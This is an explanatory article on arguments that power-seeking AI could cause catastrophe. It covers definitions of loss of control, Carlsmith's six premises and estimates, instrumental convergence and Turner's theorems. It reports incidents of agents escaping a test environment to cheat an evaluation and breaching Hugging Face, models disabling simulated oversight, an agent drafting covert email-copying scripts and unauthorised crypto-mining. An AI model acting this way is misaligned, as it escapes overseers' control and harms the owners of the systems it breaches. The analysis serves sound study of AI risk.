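# Power-seeking AI in arguments about catastrophic risk: loss of control and gradual disempowerment

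## What do power-seeking, loss of control and disempowerment mean?

Power-seeking AI is artificial intelligence that acts to gain or keep power in ways its developers and users did not intend. Many people who think AI could cause a catastrophe argue that an AI system could acquire money, computers or influence that nobody meant it to have, and that people could try to take them back and fail. There are two main accounts of how people could lose control. In the first, AI systems seek power and work against human control. In the second, called gradual disempowerment, people hand over work and decisions until they have little influence left. Its proponents hold that this could happen without any AI seeking power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry about losing control to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who helped to found the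 field of computing.

### Power, and three ways an AI could come by it

In these arguments, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computing resources, legal authority and control of infrastructure all provide it. A master key gives its holder power because it helps with nearly anything they might later want to do in the building, while a key that opens only one cupboard gives hardly any. A caretaker who quietly has a copy of the master key cut is seeking power in a small way.

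An agent can seek power as a final goal, meaning for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, meaning because it helps the agent achieve something else. Money, for example, is an instrumental goal for someone saving for a house, but a final goal for a miser who just likes to watch the balance rise. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of final goals.

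Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a system that can run programs and send messages as well as write text) to organise a conference. The agent might gain computing resources because the company told it to open an account with a cloud provider and spend up to a limit. Or it might find that its scheduling program runs faster on more machines, and take over idle ones elsewhere in the company without asking. The strangest possibility is that it might seek control of the machines as an end in itself, regardless of what happened to the conference.

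Most arguments about catastrophe concern an AI that takes power without permission because power helps with its task. Bengio and colleagues consider people who might deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think it right, but they describe a more common concern that a system has acquired the wrong goal and then, for example, resists shutdown "in order to continue pursuing" it. This version is appealing partly because it requires few assumptions. A capable planner with an ordinary task might seek power even if nobody built it to want domination, provided it gives no weight to permission.

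Something like this has happened at least once. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A United Nations panel examined the episode. In a passage quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel writes that the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation and "pursued intermediate goals such as escaping their restricted testing environment". On that reading, the agents gained access to other people's computers in order to get a better score.

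The lines between the cases are not sharp. Permission comes in degrees. In a laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. It is debatable whether "at all costs" amounted to permission. It is also hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether it seeks power as a means or as an end. The Hindustan Times reports that agents running on ROME, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency. Money is a form of power, but the attempts alone do not show what the money was for, or whether it had any further purpose.

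Words such as "goal" and "seek" are shorthand here for how a system behaves, just as people say a chess program is going after the queen without meaning that it feels desire. Bengio and colleagues likewise define the abilities they worry about by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether the system is conscious.

### Loss of control and its three conditions

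The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that more than 100 experts worked on, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A lapse that people could easily correct would not count.

Bengio and colleagues name three necessary conditions: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a harmful propensity, and people deploy it in an environment that gives it the opportunity.

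The capabilities include hiding behaviour from overseers, planning and acting independently in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control of the system. Experts disagree about exactly which capabilities are needed and at what level. The authors add that a system would have to use several of them together, over long periods and in the real world, and in February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not do this.

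Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the chance, as opposed to what it is able to do. Power-seeking and misalignment both belong to this part of the definition. A misaligned AI has goals, or behaves as if it had goals, that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Misalignment need not involve any power. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. The chatbot was misaligned in their sense because nobody had intended such output, but it gained nothing from the threat. A harmful propensity also need not come from misalignment, since a person could instruct a system to undermine control.

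Three features of the environment matter: how critical the systems are that the AI works with, what access it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The environment is the condition that people control most directly, though competition pushes companies to loosen their restrictions.

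Bengio and colleagues restrict their discussion to active loss of control, in which AI systems act to undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions, much as a driver who has followed a satnav for ten years may no longer be able to find the way without it. They mention passive loss of control in a footnote and partly cover similar scenarios in a separate chapter on human autonomy. This choice of scope is not a judgment about which kind is more likely. The three conditions don't cover passive loss of control, because it requires no harmful propensity in the AI.

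Loss of control can be sudden or gradual, whether it is active or passive. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and treats these as two separate distinctions. An AI could, for example, gather power against human wishes over many years. The distinctions are easy to confuse because the best-known active scenarios are fast and the passive ones slow.

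### Wider and narrower definitions

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which Barrett and colleagues quote, defines loss of control differently, as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists eight possible sources: misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes of goal, power-seeking behaviour, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. Loss of control could therefore happen without power-seeking. The list doesn't show how the sources are connected. In the usual argument, a misaligned goal gives a system reason to seek power, and deception and resistance to changes of goal are ways of keeping it.

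*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replaced the single boundary with three degrees. It drew 12 concrete scenarios from 130 works and placed them on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as a national one. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and the paper's example is human extinction. The paper describes the borders between the degrees as approximate. Because there are only 12 scenarios and economic impact stands in for both scales,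 the degrees are more useful for describing scenarios than for measuring them.

The most recent definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the body of 40 experts that examined the Hugging Face breach for the United Nations. Its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or ..." an autonomous AI system. This definition omits the difficulty of regaining control, which is half of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

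The difference is easy to overlook because Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and also co-chairs the panel. In the press release he names three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says that in the summer of 2026 "all three came together in a real system". These conditions are milder than those in the *International AI Safety Report*. The agents were capable enough to pursue a goal nobody had given them, but people were still able to stop them. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, though it adds that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

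A much milder incident illustrates the disagreement. On 18 November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote the scripts after its context (the text it was working from) was reset, but it never ran them and sent no email. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was not sure.

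| Definition | What has to be true | Do the email scripts count? |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, as Stix and colleagues quote it | The AI does any one of several things, such as acting against its instructions or beyond its intended scope | Yes |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | Arguable |
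| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Arguable |
| Stix and colleagues | At the lowest degree, some harm or inconvenience | A deviation at most |
| Bengio and colleagues | The system is outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |

Whether the arguable entries qualify depends on what "reliably" means. An agent's operators are not reliably directing it, at least while it drafts a scheme for copying private email. But nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that anyone tried and failed to stop it.

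Whether loss of control is already happening therefore depends on the definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were under way, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. Under the definition of Bengio and colleagues, the number would very probably be zero. Both uses can be reasonable, since a regulator who wants early warning needs a broad definition. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), offers a helpful middle way by treating behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios rather than as loss of control itself.

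### Disempowerment, takeover and existential catastrophe

Loss of control means that people can no longer steer AI systems. Disempowerment means that people lose most of their ability to influence what happens to them and to their society. A tenant is disempowered at home, for example, if the landlord decides the rent, the repairs and who may visit. Loss of control and disempowerment often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A program that has escaped onto a few forgotten servers is out of control but has disempowered nobody. A government with full control of its AI might still disempower nearly all of its citizens.

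Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. Something similar can happen to a small town when its factory, newspaper and bank branch leave one after another, each for sensible reasons, and residents discover that decisions about the town are now all made elsewhere. Stix and colleagues excluded disempowerment from their three degrees of loss of control as too uncertain, so their scale is a poor guide to this kind of loss.

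In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity as a whole against its will. The closest familiar comparison is a coup. Much power-seeking falls short of a takeover. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but lacked two main escalations: the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

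Three terms describe how bad the outcome could be. A catastrophe is harm on a vast scale, such as a pandemic that kills millions, from which humanity can recover. Extinction is the death of everyone. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. It therefore includes some futures in which people survive, much as a life sentence with no prospect of release can ruin a person's future without killing them.

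Loss of control does not by itself determine which of these outcomes follows. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity credible, while others find them implausible. Barrett and colleagues count the lasting disempowerment of humanity as an existential risk in itself, alongside extinction and a collapse without recovery. Under the definition based on lost potential, disempowerment counts only if it would destroy most of what humanity could have become, and philosophers disagree about whether it would.

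## How does the argument run from a power-seeking AI to catastrophe?

A leading version of the argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith later cut it down to a book chapter, published in 2025, with the same six premises. He argues that there is a real chance that all of the following will happen by 2070:

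1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of a certain capable, planning kind.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with a very large impact.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
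6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right.

### The kind of system Carlsmith means

Carlsmith calls the systems in the first premise APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

Advanced capability means a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The system need not be good at everything, and it may consist of many smaller programs working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this threshold below "human-level AI" and superintelligence, and he accepts that some systems meeting it might not be very threatening.

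Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to reach an objective, using a model of the world. A cook does this when he starts the rice twenty minutes before the fish so that both are ready together. A thermostat doesn't plan in this sense, and neither does a program that writes a business plan on request, since it isn't choosing its words to make the business succeed.

Strategic awareness means that the system's model of the world is good enough to predict what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use these predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is a very good planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the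 game.

The argument depends on all three properties. A planner that knows only about Go will never plan to take over a data centre. A system that understands power but makes no plans will not act on that understanding, and one that plans to gain power but lacks the skill will probably fail.

### What each premise adds

The first premise is only that building APS systems will become possible and affordable. It would be false if progress stalled, or if the systems cost more than anyone could pay. Carlsmith relied on forecasts available in 2021, including one from a model that extrapolated from the human brain and from trends in machine learning.

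The second premise adds that there will be demand for these systems, since many feasible things are never built because few people have a use for them. Carlsmith expects demand mainly because planning and understanding the wider situation help with much of the work people want done, such as running a company or a series of experiments. He uses "incentive" broadly. If the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, he would say there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants them to be flammable. Similarly, developers might end up with a planning system because the cheapest training method happens to produce one.

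The second premise would be false if narrower systems did the work just as well. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously because people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine would need for a task. But dividing the work among narrower systems may not avoid the problem, because together they might form an APS system even if none of them is one by itself. For example, one program might propose plans for a company, another predict the profits and a third check whether the plans are legal.

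The third premise is about alignment and compares two difficulties. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but not misaligned. The premise concerns whether a system would seek power in the situations it would actually meet after deployment, so a dangerous tendency that nothing ever triggers would not count against the system.

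The third premise could fail in two main ways. Safe systems might be fairly easy to build, for example because training against visible power-seeking removes most of the tendency. Or unsafe systems might be so easy to spot that nobody wants to deploy them. Developers have good reasons to look for problems, and Carlsmith gives the example of Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He worries most about a system that does superbly in tests, because it might be hiding its aims or might misbehave in situations the tests missed.

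The first three premises describe which systems people could build, which ones they would want, and what tendencies those systems might have, so nothing has gone wrong yet. In the fourth premise, some of the systems actually seek power in the world.

Carlsmith uses an electricity grid to show why power-seeking matters. Suppose an AI that should supply two towns has a flaw in its objectives that makes it supply only one of them in certain storms. This misaligned behaviour could do serious harm, but the AI is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to remove it from the grid. The harm from a system that does not seek power is limited by the power it already has. That harm may be hard to clean up, as nuclear contamination is, but the system will not resist people's attempts to stop it.

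The usual reason for expecting misaligned systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with nearly any goal. Carlsmith's fourth premise also requires this power-seeking to have a large effect, and he suggests more than a trillion dollars of total damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as its own set of claims, including a milder one that some capable, misaligned systems seek power to achieve their goals. A small incident could confirm the milder claim but not Carlsmith's. His premise would be false if smaller incidents frightened people into fixing the problem in time, or if the systems' aims were too short-term or their abilities too limited for them to do that much damage.

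A trillion dollars of damage is still far from the end of human control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, yet the pandemic did not permanently disempower any government. His fifth premise is therefore that the power-seeking grows until humans permanently lose control. No single system has to take over, because he counts the combined effect of all the power-seeking. The premise would be false if people contained the systems and then changed how they built them, through product recalls, laws, treaties or bans. He points out that societies do sometimes hold back from a technology, as when countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and people refrained from cloning humans. He expects this to be harder if AI abilities grow very quickly, or if safe systems cost more than risky ones.

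The sixth premise is a value judgment. Someone could accept everything up to this point and still deny that the result would be an existential catastrophe, for instance because they expect the AI systems to create a good future of their own. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, though he says he has not thought about it very much. He is concerned that AI systems might take power from people who never chose to give it up, but he does not assume that humans should always keep it.

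### What the estimates come to

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true. For example, if a train has a 50% chance of running, and an 80% chance of being on time if it runs, it has a 40% chance of running on time.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Chance that every premise so far is true |
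|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power with a very large impact | 65% | 14% |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe from his six premises at about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that do not fit all six.

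The product changes in proportion to each estimate. If the alignment premise is 80% likely rather than 40%, the product doubles from 5.1% to about 10%. If the chance that power-seeking grows to the disempowerment of humanity is 10%, the product falls to 1.3%. Making the last premise certain raises it only to 5.4%. Small changes in the same direction also compound. Adding ten percentage points to every estimate, up to a maximum of 100%, gives 12.7%, and subtracting ten from every estimate gives 1.6%.

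Carlsmith found the same instability in his own views. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so it is unclear which ones he had come to think more likely.

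The premises in the table are less independent than they look. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that instrumental convergence supports two of them. It is a reason to think that misaligned systems will seek power and that aligned ones are hard to build, because it is hard to find a useful goal that power would not help with. A reader who came to doubt instrumental convergence should lower both estimates. Halving both would cut Carlsmith's overall estimate to about 1.3%.

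### Does multiplying the steps give too low an answer?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Carlsmith that the risk is at least 5% but thinks it is far higher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he refers to a "multi-stage fallacy", in which breaking a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is.

The multiplication is sound, but there is a problem with the numbers people put into it. Many people feel overconfident calling something 98% likely, so they say 90% to be modest. Over six premises, that change lowers the product from 89% to 53%.

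Estimating the probability of the fifth premise also requires imagining that the earlier premises have come true, which is hard to do properly. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would probably have ignored a number of warnings, which would be a reason to doubt that they would handle the next stage well. Someone who makes the estimate while picturing today's world will overlook this reason.

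Multiplying the six estimates gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, and catastrophe could also come by routes that the list leaves out. A system might escape from a laboratory before anybody decides to deploy it, or a scientist might build one out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, raises the related objection that the six premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular AI system is to disempower humanity. He argues that they should also ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys a system that could. The second question can look much more worrying when there are many developers. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of a disastrous failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%. In reality the risks are not independent, because developers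 copy one another's methods and tend to succeed or fail together, but the example shows how small risks can add up.

Carlsmith himself had listed the three possible biases in the report. He accepts that if the separate estimates are right, their product is a lower limit on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. But he replies that using fewer steps in an argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. He told Lifland that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which no one deploys a dangerous system. However, he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would be too broad, because it would bring in matters such as the misuse of well-behaved AI.

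Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises: that APS systems become feasible, that aligned ones are much harder to build, and that misaligned ones disempower people on the scale of an existential catastrophe. He assigned these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The similar result is only weak evidence against bias because, as he admits, he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

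Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Both men were now multiplying probabilities for the same three premises, so the number of steps cannot explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares concludes that they disagree substantially about AI. Rohin Shah, who summarised both documents in the Alignment Newsletter, used his own numbers in Carlsmith's argument and got about 4%.

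An opposite worry is that a chain of events can feel likelier than it is because it makes a good story. One form of this is what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, in which people sometimes judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of the events in it. "My neighbour will move to Spain after a quarrel with her sister" can sound more plausible than "my neighbour will move to Spain", although it cannot be more probable. Some forecasters break predictions into steps to guard against this. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own scenario, which seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go". He added that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

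A long list of fairly plausible routes to disaster can mislead in a similar way, because it can be persuasive even if each route is much less likely than it sounds. Carlsmith's figure is probably best used as an estimate for one route. It should go up somewhat to account for the routes he leaves out, but by much less than estimates vary because of disagreement over the premises.

### Dung's version

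The philosopher Leonard Dung published a related version of the argument in 2024. Like Carlsmith, Dung relies on instrumental convergence. In Thorstad's comparison, the main difference is how they define misalignment. Carlsmith defines it by what a system does, while Dung considers a model misaligned if its goals or values do not match those its designers want it to have.

If an AI has an unwanted goal but never acts on it, Dung would call it misaligned, while Carlsmith would find no misaligned behaviour. Dung's definition makes it easier to show that people will build misaligned AI, but leaves more to prove about what such an AI would do. Thorstad observes that if misalignment means having any undesirable goal, then a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. The system would need a much worse flaw to be willing to disempower humanity.

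### What had changed by late 2026

Carlsmith wrote his report in the time of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and could not tell whether a system like it planned. By late 2026, the Hugging Face breach had made it much harder to doubt that AI systems plan. Companies are already training and deploying planning systems, so it has also become hard to argue that nobody will want them.

Events have therefore supported the second premise most, and the first almost as much. People can still dispute whether systems are capable enough to satisfy the first. The breach casts some doubt on the judgment in the *International AI Safety Report*, some months earlier, that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. A system can also meet Carlsmith's threshold for an APS system without being able to escape human control permanently.

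If the first two premises are certain and the other estimates stay the same, the product of Carlsmith's estimates rises from about 5% to about 10%. An early arrival might also raise the estimate for the alignment premise. Carlsmith gave it only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem, and Soares likewise said he would be much more hopeful if very capable AI came after 2070.

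The breach makes it harder to deny one part of the fourth premise, that some AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, but it came nowhere near the trillion dollars of damage that the premise also requires. It could even make the premise less likely, because Carlsmith expects early and limited failures to prompt corrections. Whether those corrections happen will also affect the fifth premise, which the breach did little to settle. The sixth premise is about what would be good or bad for humanity's future, so such an incident has almost no bearing on it.

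The breach also partly supports Soares's complaint about missing routes. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns deployed systems, but the agents were still in training and testing. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for what can happen when a system escapes from testing and gains influence in the world, and he mentions it as a route that his six premises do not fully cover. When he asked Soares which other routes he had in mind, this was the main one.

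## Does almost any goal give an AI a reason to seek power?

Two of Carlsmith's premises rely on instrumental convergence, an idea older than his report. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably all have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the idea its name and its usual wording. His thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

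Survival is the simplest example. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it continues to exist. Bostrom's other examples are keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers have used "power" as a general name for most of the items on his list, though power itself was not one of them.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that few people have a drive to fill in their tax return, yet people with very different aims do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims. Carlsmith makes a similar point against critics who suspect that people are projecting their own appetite for power onto machines. The argument starts from the usefulness of power to anyone trying to achieve something, rather than from the fact that humans seek it.

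Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant system's only goal might be to count grains of sand. If both claims are true, making a system more intelligent does not guarantee decent aims, and even a silly aim could lead it to seek things that people also need.

Goal preservation is a more doubtful item on the list than it looks. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because it will do less to achieve them later if it no longer has them. He allowed exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal, so dropping it does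 not mean neglecting the means to any goal the agent has. This objection does not affect the reasons to seek survival and resources.

### Useful, worth pursuing, and worth a catastrophe

Bostrom's sentence contains an inference from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad separates the two and adds a third claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Usefulness:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
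- **Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

The claim that power is useful is the easiest to accept, but it depends on what "power" means. If power means being able to achieve one's ends without any drawbacks, it is undeniably useful. If it means having more options, the claim is less certain, because choosing among many options takes time and having more options than others can cause resentment. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two existing kinds of account supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

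An agent can have good reason not to pursue something useful, because the effort and risk of getting it can outweigh the benefit. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives himself as an example in *Instrumental divergence* (2024). A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he might well fail. He also imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this AI to stop to develop new technology or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

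An obvious reply is that seeking power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about side effects, which matter only to an agent that minds them. But the risk of failure is also a drawback, and it depends largely on ability. A system that could take over a data centre in a second, with almost no chance of being caught, would have fewer reasons to hold back than a person, whatever it wanted.

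Thorstad doubts the step to pursuit for a different reason. He argues that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. He could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also objects that stories about convergence usually feature an agent with one overriding goal, whereas living things balance many values and language models get most of theirs from human writing.

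Having many values is only a partial safeguard, however. It prevents a particular grab for power only if one of those values weighs strongly enough against it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned from a great deal of human writing, but they still sought access that nobody had given them.

Catastrophic pursuit is a much stronger claim still, because it concerns how much power an agent would seek. As Thorstad observes, most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of humanity. Most people would find world domination unappealing even if they thought they could achieve it. An AI might likewise take an extra hour of computing time without permission but have no desire to control a government. An argument for Carlsmith's fifth premise has to explain why the AI would go on to seek more power than that.

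Some proponents also treat these as separate steps. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that many goals reward power-seeking, that training would reinforce such goals, and that the resulting systems could gain control.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to turn the informal argument into a mathematical one. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards.

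The model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, as in a board game where a counter's possible moves depend on its current square and not on how it got there. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest total reward.

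Future rewards count for less, by a factor called the discount rate, γ (gamma). If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

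POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn from it. E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

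Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a passage with doors to three rooms, choose one room, and stay there permanently. A random number generator gives each of these four end states a reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

Shutdown has only one number, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. From the passage, the agent can choose the best of three numbers, which averages 3/4, so the passage's power is 3/4. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it heads for the best of the four end states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers shutdown one time in four. An agent that looked only one step ahead would instead compare shutdown with the passage itself, and would prefer shutdown half the time if the passage also had a random reward.

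To say what holds for "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states, so the theorem does not assume that rewards are random. Suppose the four end states are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, which makes going on the better choice in those 18.

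"Most" means that one option never loses such a vote, whatever the starting numbers, though it can tie, for example when every state is worth the same. The theorem therefore guarantees less than the three-to-one result in the small case.

Turner and colleagues prove two main results. One applies at every discount rate. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of everything another action offers, with the states relabelled, then the first action tends to be optimal and to give more power. Few environments have that much symmetry. The other result needs much less symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state that they could stay in for good, as long as other such states are available. Shutdown is one such state and has no way out, so for most reward functions these agents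 avoid it altogether.

In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can either die immediately or survive and reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues show that staying alive tends to be optimal across the reward functions they consider, most of which have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

They also acknowledge limits to their theory, since having more power is not always the better choice. One road might lead directly to two towns, while another leads to a third town and reaches the first two only by a detour. In their equivalent example, the second road has a power of 3/4 and the first 2/3, because the second gives access to all three towns. But an agent with random preferences takes the second road only one time in three, when the third town is the one it wants most.

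The theory also assumes that the agent knows the best policy, and real agents often don't. By its definition of power, anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers would win. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxed this assumption and showed that similar tendencies arise in many imperfect decision procedures, provided they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a procedure's goal can change what it chooses.

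### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

In one objection, Thorstad changes the environment by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state in Dreamland stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland has twelve states, each with its own random reward, the small case now has fifteen end states. The best one is in Dreamland twelve times out of fifteen.

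| Where the agent can go | End states there | Power | How often the best end state is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 1 time in 4 |
| The three rooms | 3 | 3/4 | 3 times in 4 |
| Dreamland, in place of shutdown | 12 | 12/13 | 12 times in 15 |
| The three rooms, with Dreamland available | 3 | 3/4 | 3 times in 15 |

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with an awkward choice. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then giving every AI a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see twelve ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument that most agents would avoid shutdown also depended on the number of states.

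He is right about the counting. If all twelve states share one random value, the agent prefers Dreamland only one time in four, as often as it preferred shutdown. Having more states does not make the agent more likely to choose Dreamland if they differ only in ways it does not care about. The answer therefore depends on which differences the agent cares about, which cannot be determined from a diagram of the environment.

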